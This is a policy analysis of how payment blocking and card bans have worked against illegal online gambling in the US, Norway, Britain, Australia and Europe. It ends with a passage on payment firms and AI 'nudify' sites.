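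VNLOK summoned Meta to court in September 2026. Two months later, Meta had still not responded, according to *The best way to fight a juggernaut* (Bjoerck, 2026). By then VNLOK had also asked the European Commission to investigate Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms must deal with illegal content (Tupikova, 2026, *VNLOK Files DSA Complaint Against Meta Over Gambling Ads*).

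In France, the lottery operator FDJ United has sued Meta over ads that allegedly copied its branding to send people to unauthorised casinos. An employee reviewing such an ad may mistake it for a licensed company's. However, Meta has a record of who paid for the ad and which website it links to, and could check both against the list of licensed operators.

Denmark's gambling regulator and the head of the European Gaming and Betting Association, which represents licensed operators, both said in November 2026 that fighting illegal gambling now depended on Meta, Google and payment firms. The association's members would gain if platforms turned away their unlicensed rivals, but the regulator has no commercial interest in this.

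Anders Dorph, who runs the Danish regulator, also gave up a statistic that had made Denmark a model for other countries. The regulator had said for years that licensed companies captured 93 percent of Danish online gambling, but Dorph said this "isn't really true any longer", according to *Can Big Tech and the banks starve Europe's black market?* (Bjoerck, 2026). The consultancy H2 Gambling Capital lowered its estimate to 78 percent after it began counting cryptocurrency casinos and affiliate traffic, and the regulator's own measure of web traffic gives 82 percent. Dorph attributed part of the change to better measurement, so the illegal share has probably not tripled, although the raw numbers would suggest that it has.

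A recent survey found that only 6 to 7 percent of Danish gamblers used illegal sites. If these gamblers account for about a fifth of online gambling, they each gamble roughly three or four times as much as everyone else. The estimate is crude, because people who use illegal sites may not admit it and may also use legal ones. But it suggests that much of the illegal market consists of heavy gamblers, who are unlikely to need an ad to find a casino.

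### Advertising compared with payments

An ad network has the ad, the website's address and usually the viewer's country, whereas a card issuer has little more than the merchant category code. The network could therefore accept a bookmaker's ads in countries where the bookmaker has a licence and refuse them elsewhere. App stores can also inspect what they carry. Denmark's regulator has reported better cooperation from app store owners, according to *Denmark boosts illegal gambling enforcement, improving cooperation with app store owners* (Evans, 2026).

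Ad networks have less reason of their own to act than card issuers did, though, because they earn money from casinos and bear none of the fraud and bad debts that led issuers to start blocking payments. Licensed operators in the Netherlands have the same motive to report illegal rivals as brand owners have to report counterfeits. But card companies had agreed to a procedure for handling brand owners' complaints, while the operators' trade association, VNLOK, has had to go to court.

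Refusing an ad also doesn't stop customers who already know the site. PartyPoker.com still had millions of American visitors in September 2006, more than two years after Google and Yahoo had stopped selling gambling ads. A payment block can stop regular customers as well as new ones.

Suppose 20 of every 100 customers at a hypothetical casino are new each year, and half of those come through ads. If all the ads disappeared and nothing replaced them, the casino would have 10 percent fewer customers in the first year. The loss would grow in later years as regular players left, unless affiliates and search results brought in enough new ones.

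## Side effects on lawful businesses, players and banks

The 2006 Act exempted several kinds of gambling, but the exempt businesses still had trouble collecting payments from customers. Their records of declined cards provide some of the few reliable figures on how payment blocking affected people who were not breaking the law. Other harms often blamed on the Act, such as frozen poker balances and a lost trade case, mostly had other causes.

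### Declined cards at licensed sites

The state lotteries' trade association, NASPL (2007), warned the regulators that lotteries would lose lawful ticket sales if they had to use code 7995, because card issuers already widely blocked it.

On 1 June 2010, the day banks had to comply with Regulation GG, Mastercard began classifying all gambling payments, including those for lottery tickets, as cash. Some New Yorkers who bought tickets by subscription then had to pay cash-advance fees and interest, according to American Banker's *MasterCard Fees Irk Lottery Officials, Ticket Buyers*. The timing makes these charges the clearest case of harm from the payment rule itself. The New York Lottery, which had about 22,000 subscribers who paid by credit card, was getting 10 to 15 complaints a day. It had stopped taking Visa because Visa was preparing to move lottery sales from a government-services code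 to a gambling code.

Racing companies feared serious harm from the rule. *New credit rules could impact account wagering* (Hegarty, 2010) quoted the general counsel of the betting company TVG, who called it "the most catastrophic threat to our business right now". He had not yet seen any real effect, but the rule was only three days old.

New Jersey's licensed casinos began taking online bets in November 2013. By April 2014, issuers had approved 73 percent of attempted Mastercard payments and 44 percent of Visa payments, a state official told the Associated Press. American Express and Discover approved none. CAMS, a company that routed payments for the Borgata and two Trump casinos, said 42 to 46 percent of card payments succeeded each month. Its rates were nearly identical in Nevada and at the Illinois state lottery.

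CAMS said that 60 percent of customers whose cards failed then paid by bank transfer. At an approval rate of 44 percent, 56 of every 100 customers would have had a card declined, and about 34 of them would have paid by bank transfer. Some of the other 22 probably used an e-wallet, so the casinos probably lost fewer than 22. The share who switched payment methods, at least 60 percent, is close to the rough estimate for offshore casinos in 2002, but a licensed casino could open an American bank account in its own name and did not need to pose as another business, such as a golf shop.

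CAMS's chief executive called low card acceptance "the single biggest thing" holding the New Jersey market back. The state's governor had forecast $1 billion in first-year revenue, but by April 2014 analysts expected about $200 million. Declined cards can explain only a small part of that gap. If the 22% of customers who were lost had gambled as much as everyone else, revenue would have been about $256 million.

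In a similar case, Keefe's *Illinois online lotto sales fall flat* reports that the state sold $2.2 million of lottery tickets online between March and July 2012, when its private operator had predicted at least $78 million. The head of the lottery blamed long sign-up forms.

The head of the National Thoroughbred Racing Association (NTRA) said in TDN's *Chase Bank Accepting Transactions With ADWs* that racing companies' customers mainly use credit cards to open new accounts, and that most betting companies found they lost new customers whose cards failed.

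### Why banks refused lawful bets

Around the start of 2014, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Capital One, American Express and Discover all refused online gambling payments on their credit cards, even in states where the gambling was legal. The banks would not explain why, but consultants told American Banker that banks were not confident they could tell a state-licensed site from an offshore one. The consultants said banks also feared being held responsible if a site's location check failed and someone in Pennsylvania gambled in New Jersey. Other worries were money laundering and news stories featuring children or problem gamblers.

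Licensed online gambling was too small a business to be worth the trouble for banks. One estimate put the industry's 2013 revenue at $30 million nationwide. A bank risked a penalty if it accepted a payment for an unlawful bet, but if it wrongly refused a lawful one, it lost only a small fee and the 2006 Act gave it legal protection.

The Act caused only part of this reluctance. American Express and Discover had refused gambling merchants since at least 2002, and American Express told the Associated Press that it "does not do business with high-risk industries". Payment companies had also told the regulators that gambling brought higher losses. But NASPL pointed out that nobody had produced evidence of such losses on lottery sales, which issuers' filters would block anyway.

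### New codes for licensed gambling

If banks refused lawful bets because they could not recognise them, better codes should have helped. New Jersey's figures give some support to this idea. Mastercard's approval rate there was much higher than Visa's, possibly because the two networks used different codes. Sharkey (2015), in *Positive Change Coming This Month for i-Gaming Transactions*, explained that Mastercard used code 9754 for internet gambling, while Visa used 7995 with an extra marker for regulated sites. An issuer that declined everything under 7995 would have stopped licensed casinos' Visa payments but not their Mastercard payments.

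On 17 April 2015 the four main card networks introduced three shared codes: 7800 for government-owned lotteries, 7801 for licensed online casinos and 7802 for licensed horse and dog racing. Sharkey, an executive at the payment processor Vantiv, said banks' main concern had been that they could not distinguish one kind of gambling from another, and that the codes had dealt with this.

More than three years later, most of the same banks were still refusing. Bank of America, Capital One, Chase, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and American Express did not generally allow online gambling on their cards, according to Perrotta's *Card Schemes And Issuers Grapple With U.S. Sports Betting Dilemma* (2018). A code for lawful gambling also makes lawful gambling easier to block. Citibank's *New Merchant Category Codes Provide Additional Audit Detail* lists all three as "SIN Codes" that holders of its government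 cards could not use.

The only before-and-after figures are of poor quality. PYMNTS's *NJ Online Gaming Payments Rollout Shows Mixed Results* (2018) quotes a report that more than 75 percent of card payments failed when New Jersey's sites opened and that close to 50 percent still failed five years later. The first figure conflicts with CAMS's records, which show a 58 percent failure rate in December 2013. If 58 percent is the starting point, the improvement was slight. Payment Expert's *The key payment challenges within the US market* (2020) says that the first states to legalise had since solved many of their problems with declined cards, but gives no figures.

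Racing made clearer progress, with political help. In February 2018 Chase, the largest American card issuer, began approving credit card payments under code 7802. The NTRA credited Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman on the committee that oversees banks. Most banks had accepted debit cards for race betting for years, but Bank of America began only in August 2021 (Hegarty, 2021, *Bank of America allowing debit-card transactions for account wagering*), more than six years after the code was created.

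Customers whose cards did work often paid extra. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that large issuers mostly treated legal sports bets as cash advances and usually charged $10 or 5 percent, whichever was greater. A $20 bet could therefore cost $30 before interest. In Ohio, cash advance fees rose by more than $1 million in the first month of legal sports betting, according to the CFPB's *Credit card cash advance fees spike after legalization of sports gambling*.

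Credit card approvals are no longer a good measure of overblocking, because many refusals now result from deliberate policy. DraftKings, FanDuel and BetMGM have stopped taking credit cards, and eight states ban their use for online sports betting, according to *BetMGM Is the Latest Gambling Platform to Move Away from Credit Cards* (Nawrocki, 2026).

### Why an accurate filter can be mostly wrong

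A filter that wrongly stops only a small share of lawful payments can still stop more lawful payments than unlawful ones. In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1 percent are unlawful. Its filter catches 90 percent of the unlawful payments and wrongly stops 2 percent of the lawful ones, so it stops 9,000 unlawful payments and 19,800 lawful ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
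|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful payments | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lawful payments | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

The bank blocks 28,800 payments, and only 9,000 of them, about 31 percent, are unlawful. The filter correctly allows 98 percent of lawful payments, but these outnumber unlawful ones 99 to 1, so the remaining 2 percent amounts to 19,800 wrongly blocked payments.

Catching more of the unlawful payments would barely raise the share of blocks that are correct. If the filter caught all 10,000, that share would be about 34 percent. If it still caught 9,000 but wrongly stopped only 0.2 percent of lawful payments, the share would rise to 82 percent.

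The share of payments that are unlawful can also change while the filter stays the same. In 2002, nearly all online casinos that took American cards were offshore, so an issuer that declined everything coded as online gambling made few mistakes, at least if the Justice Department was right about the law. Once states began licensing casinos, the same policy blocked more and more lawful bets. The consultancy Regulus estimates that licensed companies took 77 percent of American online gambling spending in 2025. Charges coded as gambling are even more likely to be lawful than that figure suggests, because licensed companies code their charges honestly while offshore sites can disguise theirs.

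### Players' frozen and missing money

Regulation GG did not require anyone to freeze a player's balance. In their Federal Register notice, the regulators defined blocking as rejecting a payment, which leaves the money in the customer's account or returns it there. They also confirmed that the rule did not cover payments from a gambling site to a gambler, so it did not require banks to stop withdrawals.

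The freeze at Neteller came from a prosecution under older laws, in which the authorities seized millions of dollars that the company held for American customers (Binkley, 2008, *Remote Gaming Legislation in the United States*). When Neteller promised refunds in July 2007, customers had been unable to get their money for roughly six months. Federal prosecutors did not regard these customers as criminals. Catherine Hanaway, the US attorney in St Louis, told Congress later that year that federal law prohibited the business of taking bets but not placing them.

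Full Tilt's players could not get their money in 2011 mainly because the company did not have it. Enforcement contributed to the shortfall by cutting off Full Tilt's payment processors, but the company could have refused deposits it could not collect. PokerStars took on Full Tilt's debts to players outside the United States fifteen months after the indictments. American players had to seek compensation from the US government.

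The 2006 Act may have made such losses more likely by driving out listed companies, which had to publish audited accounts, and leaving the market to private ones. Full Tilt would have found it much harder to hide a shortfall of that size if it had been listed in London.

Still, a stock market listing did not guarantee good conduct. Neteller was listed and admitted breaking American law. PokerStars, a private company, could afford to take over a failed rival's debts. And the listed operators left because of the criminal ban on taking bets, not because of the payment rule.

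### What compliance cost

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve expected Regulation GG to affect about 7,500 banks and credit unions. They estimated that the staff time needed to set up policies and records would cost $88.5 million, and that the total first-year cost, including training, audits and legal fees, would exceed $100 million, according to Electronic Payments International. The staff time averages just under $12,000 per institution. That is a small sum for a large bank, but a lawyer quoted in American Banker's *U.S. Policymakers Push To Enforce Gambling Ban* warned that smaller firms without big compliance departments could struggle.

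About 20 of the comments on the proposed rule, nearly all from banks and their associations, argued that it would cost more than it was worth. Several warned that the rule, combined with similar laws, could drive capital abroad and weaken the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency, which seems far-fetched for a rule on this scale. Bankers made a better case against having to enforce gambling law themselves. Wayne Abernathy of the American Bankers Association told Congress that the Act was "an unprecedented delegation of governmental responsibility". Some banks suggested that telecommunications companies should block the websites instead.

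The regulators answered that they had to carry out the law Congress had passed, and that the Act already let attorneys general ask a court to have a site removed. They also refused to exempt wires, cheques and clearing-house transfers altogether, because doing so would have badly weakened the law. However, they made several practical concessions:

- Banks had to investigate only business customers, and could treat government agencies and federally supervised financial firms as low-risk without further checks.
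- A bank could tell its business customers about the ban in a simple notice. Mastercard and others had objected to rewriting millions of contracts.
- Firms initially got about a year to comply, double the time first proposed.

According to Digital Transactions' *Burden of Final UIGEA Rule May Not Be As Heavy*, Behnam Dayanim, a lawyer who advised on gambling, thought the final UIGEA rule might burden banks less than many of them had expected. He thought the burden would depend on how thorough their know-your-customer checks already were.

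The American Bankers Association had predicted that the rule would harm the competitiveness of American payment systems more than it would stop gambling businesses from profiting. There is little sign of that harm, but the association was largely right about the gambling businesses. Worldwide poker traffic did not fall after the June 2010 deadline, so the spending on compliance produced little visible reduction in play.

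### The trade dispute with Antigua

Antigua and Barbuda, where many offshore casinos were based, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2003 about US laws that predated the 2006 Act, including the Wire Act. The United States had agreed in a treaty on trade in services not to favour its own companies over foreign ones in certain industries.

The United States argued that it banned online gambling to protect public morals, which the treaty permits. As Binkley explains, the WTO accepted this defence for most gambling but not for horse racing. The Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies take bets remotely, and the Justice Department was not prosecuting them, while foreign companies that did the same risked criminal charges.

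Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year, a figure that assumed the United States would open its whole online gambling market and stop interfering with payments. In December 2007 an arbitrator counted only the revenue that Antigua had lost on horse racing and awarded $21 million a year, less than 1 percent of the claim. The arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending obligations under another trade agreement, because suspending its own commitments on services would have hurt Antigua more than the United States.

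The United States also decided to withdraw its commitment to open its gambling market, so it had to compensate other trading partners. American Banker reported that the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia accepted offers that December. The United States owed this compensation because it treated domestic and foreign companies differently, not because it made banks block payments. It had lost the case because of its special treatment of racing, yet customers of American racing companies were still having their cards declined a decade later.

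### From fantasy sports to sports betting

Fantasy sports companies gained far more from their exemption than racing companies did from theirs. Sturman (2018) observed in *New credit card transaction rules should benefit industry* that card issuers did not treat fantasy contests as gambling, so fantasy players could pay by card while licensed horse-betting companies faced obstacles. DraftKings and FanDuel used the exemption to offer daily contests for money, which they described as games of skill.

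In May 2018 the Supreme Court allowed states to legalise sports betting. Both companies already had large databases of fantasy players, and they turned many of those players into sports bettors "almost overnight", according to Vixio's *Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment* (2021). Dayanim told Vixio that a law meant to reduce gambling had ended up encouraging it.

The exemption gave DraftKings and FanDuel a head start, but legalising sports betting took a lawsuit led by New Jersey and new laws in dozens of states, and other gambling companies entered the market too. DraftKings and FanDuel also lost an advantage in card payments when they began taking bets. DraftKings opened its New Jersey sportsbook in August 2018 under code 7801, the code for licensed casinos, and Perrotta reported that customers who had paid for fantasy contests by card might now find the same card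 declined.

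## Payment blocks and card bans in other countries

Many countries besides the United States block payments to offshore casinos, but hardly anyone has measured the results. In 2018, about 30 percent of countries in the European Economic Area had some way of blocking payments, and 60 percent blocked websites. Researchers who reviewed the academic evidence on both kinds of blocking in 2023 found no study that evaluated whether payment blocking works.

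The reviewers searched four databases for work on online gambling and blocking. They got more than 146,000 results and screened the 50 most relevant from each database. Only seven studies remained after a full reading. The reviewers added one from a reference list and six country studies they already knew, for a total of 14. Only two of these tested a block technically, and both tested website blocks, in Greece and Cyprus. Individual Greek internet providers were blocking between 22 and 100 percent of the addresses on the official list.

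The search probably missed some work, since it might not have found studies that used the terms "bans" or "restrictions". The reviewers also left out publications that mentioned blocking only in passing, including much of the legal writing on the United States. But a policy that nearly a third of European countries had adopted should have produced at least one evaluation. Some governments had hardly used their powers. France's gambling regulator could block payments on its own initiative, though it needed a court decision to block a website. By 2020, it had never blocked payments.

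### Norway's ban since 2010

Norway has used its powers more than most countries have. Since 2010 it has prohibited banks from handling payments for gambling that has no Norwegian licence. Unlike Regulation GG, the ban covers winnings as well as stakes.

Norwegian banks can also judge whether a gambling payment is legal much more easily than American banks can. Only two organisations may offer online gambling in Norway: Norsk Tipping, which the state owns, and Norsk Rikstoto, a foundation that takes bets on horses. A bank can approve payments to those two and refuse every other charge under code 7995.

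Offshore casinos responded by avoiding the code. In June 2015 the Norwegian Gaming Authority wrote to the country's banks and named 11 payment companies that, in its view, worked only or mainly for unlicensed gambling sites and used other merchant codes to get past the block. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2020), which checks that Norway follows European single market rules, describes the letter in a decision on a complaint about the letter. The Gaming Authority could order banks to refuse payments to a specific account number, but it admitted it lacked the information to do so. It could only encourage the banks to act and ask them to report what they had done.

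By March 2017 the regulator had identified seven account numbers, and it ordered banks to refuse payments to and from all of them. Five belonged to foreign payment companies and two to gambling operators. Several of the payment companies said they had stopped handling unlicensed gambling, and the regulator later withdrew the order for three of them.

That is a small number of accounts for almost two years' work. Such an order is precise, so it is unlikely to overblock, but it stops working when the company opens another account. Opening an account was probably much easier than replacing an American e-check channel.

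Norway had more success defending the policy under European trade rules. The EFTA Surveillance Authority closed five complaints in 2011, on the grounds that governments have wide discretion to protect their citizens from unlicensed gambling and that the ban was proportionate. In a new complaint in 2017, the complainants challenged how Norway enforced the ban. They argued that banks would refuse all business from the named payment companies, including lawful business, and that this shut foreign competitors out of the Norwegian market.

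The authority rejected that argument in July 2020, noting that the regulator had asked the companies for evidence of any business other than gambling and had received none. This doesn't prove that they had no other business, but a payment company with lawful customers in Norway had good reason to mention them. Warning firms and asking them for evidence before naming them to the banks is also a simple safeguard, which American merchants whose card payments were declined never had.

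Norwegians still gambled offshore. *The Fight Against Illegal Online Gambling*, from IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators, gives estimates by Silje Sægrov Amble, an adviser at the Norwegian regulator. She put unlicensed gambling at nearly €250 million, compared with about €620 million for licensed gambling. About 250,000 people used unlicensed operators, spending an average of about €1,000 each. Norsk Tipping had 1.8 million customers, and even if all the licensed revenue had come from them, they would have spent an average of less than €350 each. As in Denmark, people who gamble offshore seem to gamble far more than everyone else.

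Amble also said that many foreign payment companies had left the Norwegian gambling market after hearing about the ban or receiving copies of the regulator's letters. The three withdrawn orders give this some support. But she gave no figures, and a payment company's departure reduces gambling only if its customers don't switch to another company.

### Turning the false code into evidence

Norway widened its payment ban in January 2020 and has since begun using evasion of the ban as evidence against foreign gambling sites. A foreign site breaks Norwegian law only if it targets Norway, and operators could argue that a site in English with no Norwegian advertising did not. According to Langseth and Klevmo's *Gambling law update*, a commentary from a Norwegian law firm, the regulator began telling operators in November 2024 that getting around the payment ban was enough to show that they were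 targeting Norwegians.

The regulator based this on test deposits. Its staff chose to pay by Visa or Mastercard, without selecting any third-party payment service, and found that the charge went through an intermediary under a code other than 7995. The regulator assumed that the operators had arranged this to mislead the banks.

If an offshore casino codes a Norwegian customer's charge honestly, her bank will decline it, but if the charge succeeds, the regulator can treat that as evidence of circumvention. That inference can be challenged, because a payment intermediary might choose the wrong code without the casino's knowledge. Langseth and Klevmo put "circumvention" in quotation marks and expect the approach to catch any foreign site whose payment system works for Norwegians.

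An offshore operator can ignore a Norwegian fine about as easily as an American indictment. However, from spring 2025, the regulator can also have internet providers block the website of an operator found to target Norway. Several major gambling companies began leaving Norway before the first block took effect, much as PartyGaming left the United States before any payment rule existed. Norwegians may still lawfully use foreign sites.

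### Falling gambling problems in Norway

Surveys suggest gambling problems in Norway have declined. Researchers at the University of Bergen estimated that 23,000 Norwegians were addicted to gambling, half as many as four years earlier, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*. The number at risk of developing a problem fell from 122,000 in 2019 to 93,000.

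Ståle Pallesen, one of the researchers, offered three explanations for the fall: less gambling advertising, stricter payment restrictions by the banks, and a national debt registry. Norway introduced the registry in 2019, widened the payment ban in 2020 and banned advertising by foreign gambling companies in 2021. Two surveys four years apart are not enough to separate the effects of three policies that began between them, and the pandemic occurred in the same period. The original payment ban probably did not cause the fall, since it had been in force for nine years when the 2019 survey found 122,000 people at risk.

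Norsk Tipping itself ran some of the games that caused Norwegians the most trouble. Banks do not block payments to it, so any improvement among its customers must have had a cause other than payment blocking.

### Britain's credit card ban

Britain and Australia have narrower bans, which cover credit card use at licensed gambling companies. These bans provide little evidence about offshore blocking, because they bind companies that already obey the regulator. But they show what gamblers do when a familiar way of paying stops working, which American records seldom show. Displacement to other payment methods should be higher than under a full payment block, since someone whose credit card fails can often use a debit card.

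Britain's ban on gambling with credit cards took effect in April 2020. It covers online and in-person gambling, including credit card payments made through an e-wallet. The government wanted to make it harder to gamble with borrowed money.

*Prohibition of gambling on credit cards*, a 2021 review by Britain's Gambling Commission, found no evidence of systemic breaches by companies. Bank data showed that credit card payments under the gambling code fell as expected. The main e-wallets said they were blocking gambling payments that originated from credit cards, though the regulator found some minor breaches, which the e-wallets later fixed.

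There was also little sign of people getting around the ban. Gamblers could have withdrawn cash on their credit cards or moved money from them to their bank accounts, but the bank data showed no jump in either around the time the ban began. In the regulator's surveys, more people had stopped gambling on credit than had switched to another source of borrowed money. Many respondents knew of workarounds, and some had used them.

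The regulator had received no reports of people moving to unlicensed sites because of the ban, and it found nobody in its interviews who had done so. This is weak evidence, because people do not normally report themselves to a gambling regulator, and a small set of interviews could easily miss the few heavy gamblers who matter most.

For its *Evaluation of the Credit Card Ban*, the British social research organisation NatCen compared five rounds of an existing survey from before the ban with two from after it, and interviewed 34 people, 20 of whom had gambled with a credit card. People with no gambling problems or mild ones were more likely than people with moderate or severe problems to say they had cut back on gambling with credit cards and borrowed money, although those with moderate or severe problems were the most likely to know about the ban.

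NatCen also found that most gamblers had not changed their borrowing, while the Gambling Commission reported that most former credit card users had stopped gambling with borrowed money. Both can be true, because most gamblers had probably never borrowed to gamble.

This evidence is hard to interpret because the ban began in the first weeks of the pandemic, when people's spending was also changing for other reasons. NatCen concluded that the ban's effects were difficult to distinguish from the pandemic's, and it had little chance of separating them with only two survey rounds after the ban.

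In October 2026, Britain's gambling regulator published better data on offshore gambling in the country, drawn from the bank records of people who had agreed to share them. The study found 3,426 payments to illegal operators (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*). Among people who had made such payments repeatedly, 91 percent also used licensed companies, and 45 percent scored at least 8 on a standard questionnaire, the usual threshold for problem gambling (*UKGC Study*, 2026).

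These records cover volunteers, and only payments that someone could recognise as going to an illegal site. They can't show whether the card ban sent anyone offshore, but they make the regulator's lack of reports in 2021 less reassuring. Nearly all the repeat users of illegal sites already had a licensed alternative, so gamblers don't have to give up one kind of site to start using the other. Interviews would be unlikely to reveal a shift of a few bets at a time.

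### Australia's credit card ban

Australia banned credit cards, credit-linked digital wallets and cryptocurrency at licensed online betting companies on 11 June 2024. Compliance was also high there. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), reviewed the terms and conditions of every licensed company in March 2025 and found 50 services that still mentioned the banned payment methods. All 50 had removed the references by the end of June, and the regulator opened no investigations (ACMA, 2025).

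The e61 Institute, a research body, studied the effects in *Gambling with money you don’t have* (December 2025). It used anonymised transaction data from people who had consented, so it did not have to rely on their memories of what they spent. The pandemic also no longer complicated the analysis.

After the credit card ban, people who had been betting with credit cards were 15 percent less likely to gamble, and their average spending fell by about A$50 a fortnight, according to The Straight's *Credit card ban makes small dent in online gambling spend*. About a third did not gamble at all in the six weeks after the ban. Some of them would have gone six weeks without a bet anyway, which may explain why this share is larger than the 15 percent fall.

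These figures give a rough displacement rate. The ban blocked all of this group's credit card payments to licensed companies, so *b* is 100 percent. If a third of the gamblers stopped because of the ban, *d* is about 67 percent, counting people rather than money. If the true effect was a 15 percent drop, *d* is 85 percent. Displacement also seems to have been 60 percent or more at offshore casinos in 2002 and at New Jersey's licensed sites. In each of the three cases, most people whose payments failed found another way to pay. The cases differ in almost every other way, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

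The people who stopped were mostly casual gamblers who made small bets. The researchers concluded that they stopped mainly because changing payment methods was a hassle. The affected users tended to have higher incomes and more cash than other gamblers, so few needed the credit. The study found no clear improvement in savings or debt. ClubsNSW (2026), which represents clubs with gaming machines, told its members that most high-risk gamblers had switched to debit or transaction accounts.

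Before the ban, only 2 percent of credit card accounts were used for gambling, so even a large effect on these users would barely have changed the total. Six weeks is also a short period, and some people who stopped may have started again once they entered a debit card number, which would have raised the displacement rate over time.

The British and Australian findings agree that blocking one way to pay mainly deters people who gamble little. A payment block therefore looks more effective when judged by the number of gamblers than by the amount of money gambled. This is another reason to be cautious about the American visitor counts after 2006.

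### Australia's new duty on banks

Australia will begin blocking offshore gambling payments on 1 January 2027. Under section 15J of its Interactive Gambling Act, banks and other payment firms will have to take "reasonably practicable" steps to stop money reaching prohibited or unlicensed gambling services. The Australian Government's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026) explains that the law prescribes no method because the best one may differ between institutions and between types of gambling site.

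The regulator issued guidance on 17 November 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Australia Issues Guidance To Cut Payments To Illegal Gambling Sites*, reports that the regulator expects each firm to assess how gamblers could use its products to pay illegal sites, document the assessment and base its controls on it. The regulator suggests using merchant category codes, lists of legal services and known illegal ones, and monitoring for suspicious transactions. It warns that gambling sites may change their codes and account details to avoid detection.

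This goes further than the American rule in several ways:

| | United States, Regulation GG | Norway | Australia, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments covered | To gambling sites | To and from gambling sites | To gambling sites |
| Main way of spotting them | Code 7995; checks on business customers | Code 7995; orders from the regulator | Each firm's own risk assessment, using codes, lists and monitoring |
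| Duty on the gambler's bank when she sends a transfer | None | To obey the regulator's orders | To take reasonably practicable steps |
| Official lists | None | Accounts named in orders | Blocked websites; licensed betting companies |

Australia has made the sending bank responsible, which American regulators had thought impractical. The bank must work out its own method. Under the guidance, a firm keeps its own duty even if another firm in the chain can see more of the transaction. The guidance also covers card networks, acquirers, processors, digital wallets and, in some cases, cryptocurrency businesses.

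Recent changes in how illegal sites collect money make payment blocking more practical than it was in the United States in 2008. ACMA has seen a substantial increase in illegal sites that take deposits by PayID, a system for transfers between Australian bank accounts. A site that uses PayID needs an Australian account, often somebody else's, and the bank that holds the account could lose its Australian licence. ACMA and AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, had already set up a project with banks to examine these payments, which tend to be small and numerous. Banks said that account information from ACMA's investigations helped them identify payments, and the new law gives ACMA clear authority to share it.

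Banks will also have some of the lists that American banks asked for and never got. The regulator publishes a register of licensed betting companies and a list of blocked websites. But banks cannot tell from a list of websites which accounts the sites use. The guidance says that relying on the published lists alone is unlikely to be enough, so private firms will again have to decide whether some merchants are illegal.

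Fraud gives Australian banks another reason to check gambling payments. Some fake casinos take a deposit, show the customer a growing balance and then demand a fee to release it. Australians reported losing A$1.6 million to such sites in 2025, three times as much as the year before, according to *Australia's Fake-Casino Losses Tripled to A$1.6m* (Tupikova, 2026). The sum is small for a banking system, but the victims are the banks' own customers and will complain to them.

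The risk of overblocking depends partly on penalties. The draft bill set a maximum of 5,000 penalty units, the unit Australian law uses for fines, for a company that breaches section 15J. The Australian Government's overview describes protection from lawsuits for broadcasters that refuse banned betting advertisements, but mentions none for banks that refuse payments. A bank that wrongly blocks a licensed bookmaker may therefore face more legal risk than an American bank would under the 2006 Act, though it will be able to check the bookmaker against an official register.

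Vague duties can also lead firms to produce paperwork instead of results. The regulator will judge firms by their size, role, costs and response to new threats, and by whether they can document their decisions. A bank could meet much of this standard by keeping good records while deposits still went through. Test deposits at the same illegal sites before and after 1 January would show how many payments the banks were blocking, and transaction data like e61's could show whether their customers then gambled less.

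### Action against payment companies in Europe

European trade bodies and regulators have begun to target the companies that collect money for illegal casinos. A European payment firm licensed in one country can serve merchants and customers in others, so an offshore casino's acquirer may be inside the European Union, where a regulator can reach it. American regulators usually could not reach the acquirers of offshore casinos.

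In June 2026 the European Gaming and Betting Association complained to Lithuania's central bank about Walletto, a Lithuanian payment company. *Платіжні компанії стають мішенню в боротьбі з незаконними казино* (Сизов, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on the complaint. An investigator for the association deposited £50 by debit card at iWild Casino in Denmark, where it has no licence. According to the complaint, Walletto processed the payment with an obscure reference and without the merchant code that Visa and Mastercard require for gambling.

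Walletto did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, and a single deposit can't show how much gambling business it does or whether it knew what the payment was for. The central bank declined to discuss the complaint, but it had reached a settlement with Walletto two months earlier over weaknesses in the company's money-laundering controls, transaction monitoring and customer checks. Walletto paid €290,000 and agreed to fix the problems.

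The association's licensed members, like brand owners who report counterfeits, have a commercial reason to make test purchases. A casino might also find Walletto hard to replace. Walletto is a principal member of Visa and Mastercard, which lets it sign up merchants as a bank would, and relatively few payment companies have that status. If the card networks or the central bank removed it, its gambling merchants would have to persuade another such company to take them. Visa responded to the report by saying that it prohibits illegal activity on its network and that member institutions are responsible for supervising their merchants.

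In August 2026, Denmark's financial regulator temporarily barred Inpay, a Copenhagen payment company, from taking new business customers in online gambling after finding "serious violations" of money-laundering law (Nordland, 2026, *Danish payments firm Inpay hit with injunction over AML failings*). The order stays in force until Inpay can document that the violations have stopped.

Like the Lithuanian settlement, this order rests on a payment company's duty to know its customers, so the regulator did not have to prove that any particular bet was illegal. But the order is poorly targeted, because Inpay can keep its existing gambling customers, including any illegal ones, while it must turn away a licensed casino that wants to open an account.

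## Payment companies and AI tools that make sexual images of real people

"Nudify" tools use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone, nearly always a woman, into a sexual image of her. They are the AI products most similar to offshore casinos, because small companies run them as paid websites, often from abroad and under several names, and depend on ordinary firms for payment, hosting, sign-in and search traffic.

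Nudify sites should be easier for banks to identify than illegal casinos. A bank has to check whether a casino holds a licence, but a nudify site usually advertises what it does, and almost nobody runs a lawful version. Blocking payments should still be harder, because nudify customers can switch sites more easily. Gamblers are limited to casinos they trust to pay out winnings, while nudify customers get the product immediately and for very little money. Some can also make the images at home with free open-weight models.

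### What the sites charge and who serves them

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of nudification sites. The researchers collected 24 sites from lists kept by campaign groups and from articles ranking the "top" nudify apps. Four had gone offline by July 2024, when the researchers examined the other 20 screen by screen. They thought it would be unethical to upload photographs and did not do so, so their findings cover what the sites advertised but not how well the tools worked.

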